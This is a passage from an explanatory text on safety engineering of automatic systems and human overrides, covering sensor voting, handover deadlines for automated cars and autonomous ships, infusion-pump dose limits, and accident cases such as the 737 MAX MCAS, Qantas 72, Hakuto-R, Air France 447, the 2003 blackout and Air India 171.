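Voting makes an automatic trip less dependent on any one sensor. Suppose each channel (a sensor and its wiring) wrongly signals a trip in 1 percent of safe situations and fails to signal one in 1 percent of dangerous situations. If the channels fail independently, the error rates are as follows.

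| Arrangement | Unneeded trips in safe situations | Missed trips in dangerous situations |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| 1oo2: either of two can trip | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2oo2: both of two must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2oo3: any two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With 1oo2, the system misses a danger only if both channels fail to detect it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. It trips unnecessarily if either channel gives a false signal, which is almost twice as likely as with a single channel. With 2oo2, the two probabilities are reversed. With 2oo3, the result is wrong only if at least two channels are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent, for both missed dangers and unnecessary trips.

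A third channel therefore reduces both kinds of error but requires buying and maintaining another sensor. The 1oo2 arrangement's miss rate is still about 0.02 percentage points lower than that of 2oo3, but its rate of unneeded trips is about 1.96 points higher. It is better only if missed actions matter more than about 99 times as much as unneeded ones, after weighting missed actions by how often dangerous situations occur and unneeded ones by how often safe situations occur.

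Under IEC 61511, a safety function that must reduce risk by a factor of 1,000 or more needs enough redundancy to keep working after any single dangerous fault. Both 1oo2 and 2oo3 arrangements can meet this rule, but 2oo2 cannot, because one channel stuck at a normal reading blocks the trip.

When engineers know that one of three channels has failed, they have to decide how to count its vote. If they count it as a vote to trip, either of the remaining channels can trip the system (1oo2). If they ignore it and still require two votes, both remaining channels must vote to trip (2oo2). The first option is usually safer for a boiler with a good fallback state. The choice is harder for equipment that people depend on to keep running.

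The calculation holds only if the channels' errors are independent. Suppose that one in ten of each channel's errors has a cause that affects every channel, such as ice, a wrong calibration or a shared software fault. Shared causes then produce errors in 0.1 percent of cases, however many channels there are. The other 0.9 percent are independent, and 2oo3 voting reduces them to about 0.024 percent, for a total of about 0.12 percent, four times the figure in the table. For 1oo2, missed trips rise from 0.01 to about 0.11 percent, almost eleven times as many.

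Adding identical sensors cannot bring the error rate below 0.1 percent. Adding a sensor that works on a different principle can help. For example, a pressure gauge can measure the same liquid level as a float, and ice or a calibration mistake is less likely to affect both. But engineers seldom have enough records of rare shared failures to know what fraction of failures to treat as shared, and the calculated error rate depends mostly on that fraction.

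### Asking with a deadline, then stopping

Automated lane keeping systems steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. When the system meets something it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings, the driver has a limited time to respond. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what happens in that situation.

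The car first issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. At the same time, it must suspend any films or other distractions on its screens. It keeps driving during the demand and may slow down. Within 4 seconds, it must strengthen the warning and add vibration if it has not already. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

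At a steady 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car stops about 520 metres after the first warning. At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres. For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching them.

The 10-second rule applies only when the car can still drive safely for those 10 seconds. The regulation defines a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid it. In that case, the car brakes hard or swerves without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the driving system, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

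The 10 seconds are a minimum, which protects the driver from a car that stops waiting too early. A manufacturer can choose a longer wait, but the car then spends more time in a situation it has already detected as a problem. The right deadline depends on how long drivers take to respond, which simulator experiments have measured.

The regulation also covers drivers who may be unable to answer. The car must monitor the driver continuously and count them as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver counts as unavailable, the car warns them immediately and issues a transition demand if the warning has continued for 15 seconds. A driver who unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second also triggers a demand. In the waiting model of Scerri and colleagues,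 such checks let the car estimate the chance of a reply without using up its available time waiting for one.

Taking hold of the steering wheel during a transition demand switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that the driver is looking at the road. The introduction to the regulation says the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules allow the car to reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This can work as soft or hard protection, depending on how strongly the manufacturer applies it.

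The fallback is the weak point, because a car that cannot reach the hard shoulder may stop in its own lane, where the drivers behind it have little time to react. The first version of the regulation limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. The current version permits higher speeds only for cars that can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre to reach a better place to stop.

The rules are still changing. *UN R157* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025), from a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes an amendment on restarts and lane changes that passed by 37 votes to none. In June 2026 the same UN forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as covering cars, buses and lorries. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to monitor their vehicles continuously after sale and report how they perform. Those reports could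 eventually show whether the deadlines and fallbacks work.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, four governments and a road-safety group proposed a change to handovers of control in October 2026. The vehicle would go to its fallback state whenever there is too little time for a handover, instead of starting to switch off with nobody to take over.

### A fallback that a person can override

Ships have more time to react than cars, but their operators may be ashore. On 21 May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships (IMO, 2026). The final text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The code covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but is voluntary. IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January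 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

Under the code, each ship has an operational envelope, which describes what it can do safely and under which conditions. A ship may stay within its envelope even if one system fails. If the ship as a whole can continue safely, the code calls this a degraded state and the voyage goes on. If the ship can't stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state and notify the people responsible. If it can't reach a fallback state, it should raise an alert, and a contingency plan applies.

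This arrangement lets designers prepare different fallbacks for different failures. A ship might hold its position in open water but drop anchor near a coast. Under the code, anchors should work automatically or by remote control during a fallback. A ship whose only fallback needs the engines has no fallback after an engine failure. IMO recommends keeping more than one independent fallback available at any time if the risk assessment shows a need for it.

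A person should be able to take over from the automatic navigation system immediately, by means that are simple to use and independent of that system. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), which tests a vision-language model as part of such a fallback, quotes a 2024 draft of this requirement, in which the system had to be "capable of being overridden at all times". The final version requires an override from the locations where someone can control navigation. That is more realistic, because nobody can override a crewless ship while its link to shore is down.

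Under the code, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary if the link fails or becomes too poor. If intruders take over the remote control centre, the ship's owners should have a separate means of cutting it off, and the ship should then enter a fallback state or accept control from another secure location. Even a clear command can be an ambiguous input, because it may come from the operator or from an intruder. An override that obeyed every command would be dangerous if an intruder were sending them.

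The code gives people more authority over some decisions than others. The ship's master must approve the voyage plan and every change to it, which matches level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A change of route can usually wait for that approval. But an autonomous navigation system can alter course or speed without approval to avoid a collision, because there may not be time to ask the master when another ship is approaching.

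The code has no equivalent of the car's 10 seconds. Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take responsibility, and the national authority that approves the ship must decide what this means. A fixed number would hardly suit both a small harbour vessel and a large tanker, which may need several kilometres to stop. But without one, two countries can approve similar ships with very different time allowances.

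Under the code, operators should also always be able and prepared to take over an automatic function without risk to the outcome. This is difficult when one person supervises several ships, most of which need no attention for hours. The fallback state makes up for some of the operator's delay in taking over, provided that it stays safe until somebody has understood what went wrong. In a busy strait with a strong current, a ship may obstruct others if it holds its position and is in danger itself if it drifts.

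### Limits on the doses a pump accepts

Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a rate that a nurse enters. A slip such as a missing decimal point can multiply the dose by ten. Many pumps therefore contain a drug library, in which the hospital's pharmacists set limits for each drug and type of ward. The pump warns the nurse about a dose beyond a soft limit but lets the nurse confirm it, and it will not start with a dose beyond a hard limit.

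Suppose a drug has a usual dose of 10 to 18 units, a soft limit of 20 and a hard limit of 40. The pump will block an entry of 180, warn the nurse about an entry of 25, and accept 15 without a warning, even if the doctor ordered 10. The limits catch doses that would be unusual for almost anyone, but they don't check whether a dose is right for a particular patient. They also work only if the nurse selects the correct drug, because a plausible dose of one drug can be a lethal dose of another.

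Soft limits lose their effect if they produce too many warnings. Suppose one entry in 1,000 is wrong, and the soft limit catches 90 percent of wrong entries but also questions 5 percent of correct ones. On average, 1,000 entries will produce about 50 needless warnings and 0.9 useful ones. A nurse who confirms 50 correct doses for each mistake will probably start confirming doses by habit. A wider limit would produce fewer warnings but miss more of the moderate errors.

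Hard limits avoid that habit, but they can block a dose that a patient needs. Someone who has developed a tolerance to a painkiller may need far more than the usual amount. On many pumps, the nurse can get around the block by programming the rate outside the drug library, but this removes every limit. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, recommends in its *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* (2022) that hospitals use the library for at least 95 percent of infusions. The recommendation does not show how much harm this prevents.

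Dose limits work best when there is time to check. A nurse who gets a warning while setting up a routine antibiotic can phone the pharmacy. But blocking a dose of a drug that maintains blood pressure in a patient in shock may cause harm within minutes, so the hard limits need to be wide enough that almost any dose outside them is a mistake.

### Plausibility checks, rate limits and two-step commands

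A plausibility check compares an input with what is physically possible or consistent with other information. If the temperature reading for a large tank of water jumps from 40 to 90 degrees in one second, the sensor is almost certainly wrong, because no heater could warm the water that quickly. The controller can reject the reading and use another sensor. The maritime code applies this type of check to voyage plans, which a ship's navigation system should be able to validate before following. A well-chosen threshold can also separate unusual conditions from dangerous ones, as in the relay-setting rules North American regulators made after the 2003 blackout.

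These checks can fail in real emergencies, which often produce readings the designers thought were impossible. An explosion can make pressure rise faster than any normal process would, and a controller that discards the reading will miss the explosion. Rejecting an input also leaves the system without a value, so the designers still have to decide what the system should do next.

A rate limit lets a system act on an input but restricts how fast it can respond, so an operator has time to notice an error after the response has begun. Suppose a controller can open a valve by no more than 1 percent per second. If it receives a mistaken command to open the valve fully, the valve will be only 20 percent open when an operator notices 20 seconds later. But a correct command to open fully will also take 100 seconds to carry out, so designers usually exempt emergency shutdowns from such limits.

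Designers often require two separate steps for actions that are hard to reverse. In the select-before-operate procedure of IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, an operator first selects a circuit breaker and sends the command to open or close it only after the system has confirmed the selection. Under UNECE's rules, the off switch for automated lane keeping has similar protection against accidental use, for example by requiring a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs.

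A second step to confirm a command catches slips of the hand and commands sent to the wrong device. It does little when people misunderstand the situation, because they will confirm what they already believe. The pilot near Strasbourg would probably have confirmed 3.3, the number he intended, unless the confirmation had also displayed the mode. Practice can also merge the two steps into one habitual movement. The extra step takes time, so it suits commands that can wait a few seconds, but an emergency stop button should work with one press.

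### How the patterns compare

Designers usually combine several of these patterns. For example, an automated car checks its sensors, prompts the driver, stops if the driver doesn't respond, and still brakes by itself in an emergency.

| Pattern | What it gains | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating what a person cannot do in time | Action within the time budget | Unneeded trips that a person might have prevented | The sensor is wrong, or the equipment has slowed with age |
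| Voting | Fewer errors from single faulty channels | More equipment and maintenance | One cause affects several channels |
| Asking with a deadline, then falling back | A chance for a person to correct the machine | Delay, and unneeded stops when the person is slow | Harm comes before the deadline, or the stopping place is dangerous |
| Prepared fallback with human override | Time to understand the problem, and a way to correct the machine | Lost service, and people who must stay ready | The fallback is unsafe in that place, the link is down, or an intruder sends the commands |
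| Soft limit on entered values | A second look at unusual values | Interruptions | People confirm warnings by habit, or the error is within the limit |
| Hard limit on entered values | Extreme errors cannot pass | Some correct values are blocked | People bypass the limits, or select the wrong drug |
| Plausibility check | Impossible readings are discarded | Engineering work to define what is possible | A real emergency looks impossible |
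| Rate limit | Errors do less harm before someone notices | Correct responses are slower too | The situation needs a fast, large response |
| Two-step command | Fewer accidental actions | A few seconds of delay | The person is confident and mistaken |

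## Accident investigations: machines that misjudged their sensors

Accident investigators often reconstruct a failure second by second. Their reports show what reading a machine received, which rule it applied and how long people had to intervene. The reports can prove that a rule can fail, and usually explain how, but they cannot give its error rate because investigators do not examine uneventful flights.

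### Boeing 737 MAX: acting on one sensor

The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

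The aircraft had one angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from either could activate MCAS. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS originally moved the stabiliser when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the reading exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high 5 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. At low speed, a full movement of 2.5 degrees took about 9 seconds, at 0.27 degrees per second.

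On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight because a repairer had miscalibrated it. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, the crew trimmed it back up, and 5 seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended. After they retracted the flaps, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered most of these pushes but only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

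On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. After MCAS had moved the stabiliser nose-down twice, the crew used cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, as the standard procedure required. But the stabiliser was still nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief electric nose-up inputs, which suggests that somebody had switched the motor back on. MCAS activated again 5 seconds later, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

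On the flight before Lion Air 610, a different crew flying the same aircraft with the same false reading recognised the problem and stopped it with the cutout switches. They flew on to their destination, trimming the aircraft by hand. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, reports that it had concluded from this flight that an average crew could diagnose and correct the failure without prior knowledge of it. One successful crew is weak support for that conclusion, and the crews of both accident flights failed. Even the successful crew went through several activations before using the switches, and the problem returned almost immediately when the captain switched the motor back on.

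Boeing's original safety assessment rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. This assumption followed FAA guidance, which told manufacturers to assume that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces, so the forces would not last "for any significant duration".

Boeing's pilots checked the rating in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor that would trigger the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to interpret several apparent problems at once. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded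 as Boeing had assumed. Boeing's assessment had allowed time for pilots to take the correct action, but hardly any for them to identify it.

Before allowing the aircraft to fly again, the FAA required a revised design that does not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The software now compares both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and lights a warning that requires no action from the crew.

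If the difference is smaller, the software uses the median of the two current readings and the value it used last time. If the last value was 4 degrees and the sensors now read 5 and 9, the software uses 5. If the second sensor then drops to 1 while the first stays at 5, the software still uses 5, so an oscillating sensor has little effect.

Two further changes reduce the harm if MCAS still activates wrongly. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and it must stop while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. A second flight computer also checks the first one's stabiliser commands and can block them. Boeing also corrected the alert that appears when the angle-of-attack sensors disagree, which had worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

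With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but often can't tell which sensor is right. If a wire breaks, the electronics mark that sensor's reading as invalid and MCAS continues with the other one. A bent vane or a wrong calibration produces a reading that looks valid, so when the sensors disagree, the software turns MCAS off. This works as a fallback because MCAS matters only in unusual manoeuvres. Tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour meets the rules with or without MCAS, although without it the column would again feel too light.

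In their final report, Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on inadequate training and maintenance problems as well as the software, according to Euronews (2019). They also found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction.

### Qantas 72: a filter with a short memory

With three sensors, a computer can identify one that disagrees with the other two, but it must still determine how long to ignore that sensor. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet with three independent units measuring its angle of attack. One unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down so hard that almost everyone who was not strapped in was thrown to the ceiling.

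The Australian investigators' report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), explains the rule. The computers compared all three angles and, when they were consistent, used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed significantly from the others, the computers ignored new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

This removed a single spike, because the false value had usually gone by the time the 1.2 seconds ended. But a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could enter the calculation, because the computers were just then ceasing to use the remembered value. For example, if the true angle were 2 degrees and the spike 50, the average would be 26, which would look like a severe stall, and the correct response to a real stall is to lower the nose.

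The spikes probably arose because the unit sometimes attached the label for one quantity to the value of another. It sent the false angles as valid data, without a fault message. Airbus reviewed, simulated and tested the flight control system while developing it in 1991 and 1992, but did not find the weakness.

No pilot could have stopped the first pitch-down once it started, because the computers' command lasted less than 2 seconds. The pitch-down injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt. A second, milder pitch-down followed 2 minutes and 41 seconds later. In principle, the pilots could have switched off the faulty unit in the two minutes before the first pitch-down, but they were dealing with numerous warnings, most of them spurious, and had no procedure for this failure. The investigators judged their response timely and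 appropriate.

Airbus issued a crew procedure for the failure and later redesigned the software that processes the angles. The sensor unit's maker agreed to improve the unit's self-test so that it would be more likely to detect the fault.

The ATSB report, unusually, gives some idea of how often the rule worked. Aircraft of this type and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known case in which the weakness had affected the flight path. The investigators therefore considered such an event rare enough to meet the certification requirement for a "hazardous" failure.

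Nearly all of the 28 million hours were flown without a unit producing spikes, so they do not show how well the filter handled spikes when they occurred. Investigators knew of only three times a unit had failed this way in 128 million hours of operation, and one of those failures led to a pitch-down. Three cases are too few to estimate the filter's failure rate, but one pitch-down in three failures is much less reassuring than one accident in 28 million hours.

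### Hakuto-R: rejecting a correct altitude

The computers on Qantas 72 resumed using a faulty sensor after 1.2 seconds, while the Hakuto-R lunar lander permanently stopped using a working one. The lander's Japanese operator, ispace (2023), published the findings a month after the failed landing of 26 April 2023 (Tokyo time).

The lander tracked its height in two ways. A laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground, and the computer calculated altitude from the lander's motion, using accelerometers and similar instruments. SpaceNews reports that the two measurements came to agree early in the descent.

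When ispace's lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres, the altitude measured by its rangefinder correctly rose sharply. The altitude calculated from the lander's motion did not, because the lander itself had not climbed. ispace had included a filter that rejected any measurement too far from the calculated altitude, in case the rangefinder broke or gave a wrong reading. The filter rejected the correct measurement as a fault, and from then on the software ignored the rangefinder.

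The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre per second. Its calculated altitude was zero, but it was about 5 kilometres above the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. A free fall of 5 kilometres on the Moon takes about 80 seconds and ends at nearly 130 metres per second.

To help from Earth, the operators would have had to recognise, while the fuel was running down, that the calculated altitude was wrong, and to have a command ready to bring the rejected sensor back into use. Distance alone did not rule this out, since radio signals take little more than a second to reach the Moon.

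ispace had a much better opportunity to find the problem before launch. It changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its many landing simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. A simulation with an accurate map of the crater would probably have triggered the filter. ispace responded by planning software changes and a wider range of simulations.

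The filter's limit may have been reasonable for the original landing site. Comparing the rangefinder's readings with the lander's calculated altitude was a reasonable way to test the rangefinder until the lander crossed a cliff or another sudden change in the ground. Over the crater rim, the comparison instead tested whether the ground was flat. The mistake was fatal because the filter rejected the rangefinder's readings permanently, so no later measurement could correct it.

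### Air France 447: handing the problem to the pilots

A machine that cannot determine which reading is right can also stop and leave the decision to people. An Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris did this over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, after its pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, gave inconsistent speeds. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes.

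The inconsistency disconnected the autopilot and moved the flight controls into "alternate law", according to the French investigators' summary in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Alternate law has fewer automatic protections. In normal law, this aircraft's computers prevent pilots from raising the nose so far that the wing stalls. The computers need reliable data to do this, so the pilots lost that hard protection just as they had to start flying by hand.

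The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. They needed to recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable and follow the procedure for that failure, which relies on known combinations of nose angle and engine power. The right combination keeps the aircraft near a safe speed even without a reliable airspeed reading.

AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that neither pilot called for this procedure, and that inappropriate control inputs took the aircraft outside safe flight conditions less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots did not recognise the stall or recover from it. All 228 people on board died. Neither pilot had received training in flying by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings.

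The autopilot correctly stopped relying on unreliable airspeed readings. Crews of other Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions without an accident, so the handover was not bound to fail. But it required two pilots to take control and diagnose a fault at the same time, without preparation, when the aircraft was still flying safely. The instruments that measure nose angle do not depend on the pitot probes, so an automatic system could in principle have held that angle and engine power steady for a minute or two while the crew worked out what had failed.

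The computers also rejected true readings. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, they treated the angle of attack as invalid, and the stall warning stopped although the aircraft was deeply stalled. If a pilot then lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed rose and the warning came back. A pilot who did not understand the stall could easily conclude from this that lowering the nose was wrong.

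Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that the investigators recommended better initial and recurrent training, clearer indications on the flight instruments, and a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds. Training makes a successful handover more likely, but pilots may never need this skill in their careers, so airlines have to keep practising it with them.

### The 2003 blackout: heavy load that resembled a fault

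The current from a short circuit can destroy power grid equipment within seconds, so protective relays disconnect the line automatically instead of waiting for a person to decide. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, relays disconnected a series of lines that had no short circuit, and the blackout that followed affected an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived.

During a short circuit, which engineers call a fault, the current on the line is very high and the voltage is low. A distance relay divides the voltage V by the current I to find the apparent impedance:

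Z = V / I

A low impedance reading indicates a fault. Each kilometre of line adds roughly the same impedance, so the reading also indicates how far away the fault is. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how a relay divides the grid in front of it into three zones.

| Zone | What it covers | Delay before the relay trips |
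|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 80 percent of the line | None |
| 2 | The whole line and slightly beyond | Slight |
| 3 | Well beyond the end of the line | 1 to 2 seconds |

A zone 3 relay is a backup. If a fault occurs on a neighbouring line and the equipment there fails to disconnect it, the relay does so from farther away. It has to respond to a fairly high impedance to cover that distance, which makes a remote fault harder to distinguish from a heavily loaded line.

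Suppose a line carries its full rated current at normal voltage, and call its apparent impedance 100 percent. If demand then raises the current to 150 percent and the voltage falls to 85 percent, the apparent impedance drops to 0.85 / 1.5, or about 57 percent. A relay that trips below 60 percent will disconnect the line even though the line has no fault.

The zone 3 relay on the Sammis-Star line in Ohio tripped at 16:05:57. In the previous hour, three other high-voltage lines in the area had failed after touching trees, and their power had moved to the remaining lines. Sammis-Star was by then carrying more than its emergency rating at a low voltage. The Task Force found no fault on the line, and the relay had worked as designed.

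The trip cut the last high-voltage path into northern Ohio from the south-east. Other lines took over the load, and their rising currents and falling voltages also resembled faults. Another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays with similar settings, in less than five minutes. Each unneeded trip made the next one more likely, so the relays' errors were far from independent. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

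The relays disconnected the lines before operators could respond, even though the lines could have carried the load for longer. An overloaded line heats up and sags until it touches something. The Task Force points to one Ohio line that lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating, and estimates that others might have held for 20 to 30 minutes. Operators could have used that time to relieve the lines by disconnecting some customers in Ohio. Automatic equipment could have done the same when the voltage fell, but none was installed there.

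It is less certain that people would have used the extra time well. The alarm system at FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in that part of Ohio, failed at 14:14, but according to the control room's logs, one operator learned of this only at 15:45. The first of the three lines failed at 15:05, so the operators had already had an hour in which disconnecting customers might have prevented the collapse. The Task Force concludes that the relays greatly accelerated and spread the blackout but did not cause it.

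North America's grid reliability organisation, NERC, responded with *Standard PRC-023-1* (2008), under which relay settings must not limit how much power a line can carry but must still protect the grid against every kind of fault. The first of 13 permitted methods is to set the relay so that it does not trip at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating. Engineers must check this with the voltage at 85 percent of normal and the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees (the power factor angle).

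FirstEnergy, for example, used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes for the Sammis-Star line. At 345 kilovolts, that corresponds to about 2,190 amperes and an apparent impedance of 91 ohms. At 150 percent of that current and 85 percent of that voltage, the impedance is 51 ohms. With this rating, the relay must not trip at 51 ohms or above under those conditions. Neighbouring grid operators used an emergency rating of only 1,076 megavolt-amperes for the same line. That rating would raise the limit to 63 ohms and let the relay trip at a lower load, so the protection against unneeded trips depends on how accurate the rating is.

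The 30-degree angle matters because many distance relays are more sensitive at some angles than others. A common type, with a circular trip zone, reaches farthest at around 80 degrees, an angle typical of a fault. If its reach at that angle is R ohms, its reach is R × cos(80° − 30°), or 0.64R, at 30 degrees and 0.34R at 10 degrees. Ordinary load has a small angle, but on Sammis-Star the reactive part of the flow, which increases the angle, had grown to almost ten times its level earlier in the day. A check at 10 degrees would have made the relay look much safer than it was.

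The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the standard on 18 March 2010, more than six years after the blackout, according to its *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard*. Only field records can show how often relays operate wrongly today.

### How fixing one error can cause the other

The relay standard makes unneeded trips less likely, but it also limits how far away a relay can detect a fault. In the Sammis-Star example, a relay with a circular trip zone must have a reach of less than 51 / 0.64, or about 80 ohms, at the angle typical of a fault. Other equipment has to disconnect any fault beyond that reach, and the engineers have to make sure it works.

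In the other cases too, the alternative has its own drawback. MCAS now turns off when its sensors disagree, so it will be unavailable if the aircraft really does reach a high angle of attack later in that flight. Holding the remembered angle of attack on the A330 for longer than 1.2 seconds would have stopped more spikes but delayed the response to a real change. A looser filter on Hakuto-R would have accepted the jump in altitude at the crater rim, but also a similar error from a broken rangefinder. An autopilot that stayed connected on Air France 447 might have followed a false airspeed.

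An example with invented numbers shows how a filter like the one on Hakuto-R balances the two errors. Suppose uneven ground makes true measurements differ from the calculated altitude by a normally distributed amount, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre. For measurements from a broken sensor, the difference is also centred on zero, but its standard deviation is 5 kilometres.

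| Filter | True readings rejected | False readings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects differences above 2 km | 4.6% | 31% |
| Rejects differences above 3 km | 0.27% | 45% |
| Rejects differences above 4 km | 0.006% | 58% |
| Uses a terrain map, rejects differences above 1 km | Less than 0.0001% | 16% |

When engineers change only the limit, as in the first three rows, loosening it reduces one error and increases the other. The last row assumes that a terrain map reduces the standard deviation for true measurements to 0.2 kilometres. Both errors are then rarer than with any other filter, because the extra information lets the computer set a stricter limit without rejecting more true readings.

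Some repairs avoid the trade-off by making a wrong decision less harmful. Limiting MCAS to one small movement leaves the pilots able to fly the aircraft after a false activation, though it does not make one less likely. A lander that rejected a sensor for a few seconds and then tested it again would still make mistakes, but could recover from some of them. Like a rate limit, the limit on MCAS also weakens the response to a real danger.

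Designers can overcorrect after reading an accident report, because it describes in detail the error that just killed people. After a false activation, the obvious repair is to make the system harder to activate, even if the old setting had prevented other accidents. The engineers who wrote the lander's altitude filter were guarding against a broken sensor, the kind of failure that Lion Air 610 and Qantas 72 had shown to be dangerous. Before changing a threshold, designers need to test the new setting on normal operations and real emergencies as well as on the accident that prompted the change.

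## Case reports: human instructions that may have been mistaken

A machine can check a sensor against others that measure the same thing, but an instruction usually comes from one person, and only that person knows what they meant. Questioning the instruction may obstruct the only person who understands the situation, but without that check an accidental input takes effect at once. Doctors face the same problem when a patient's instruction is unclear and the patient can't explain it.

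### Air India 171: fuel cut off just after take-off

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 took off from Ahmedabad for London Gatwick. Seconds later, the fuel switches for both engines went from RUN to CUTOFF. The engines lost power, and the aircraft hit a medical college hostel 1.7 kilometres beyond the end of the runway. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

Most of the timeline below comes from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025). STAT Times' *AAIB report finds fuel supply cut off after Air India 787 liftoff* and The Hitavada's *AI plane crashed due to fuelcut off* also describe what happened after the cutoff.

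| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:33 | The aircraft reaches V1, the take-off decision speed |
| 08:08:39 | Lift-off |
| About 08:08:42 | Airspeed peaks at 180 knots; immediately afterwards both fuel switches go to CUTOFF, one second apart |
| 08:08:47 | A small emergency turbine in the airstream starts to supply hydraulic power |
| 08:08:52 | The engine 1 switch returns to RUN |
| 08:08:56 | The engine 2 switch returns to RUN |
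| 08:09:05 | Mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | The flight recorder stops |

On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The Bureau does not identify the voices. Ryan (2026) notes in *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* that when the recorder stopped, one engine had begun to recover, while the other had relit but was not recovering. At cruising altitude the crew would have had minutes to restart the engines, but here the recorder stopped 19 seconds after the first switch returned to RUN.

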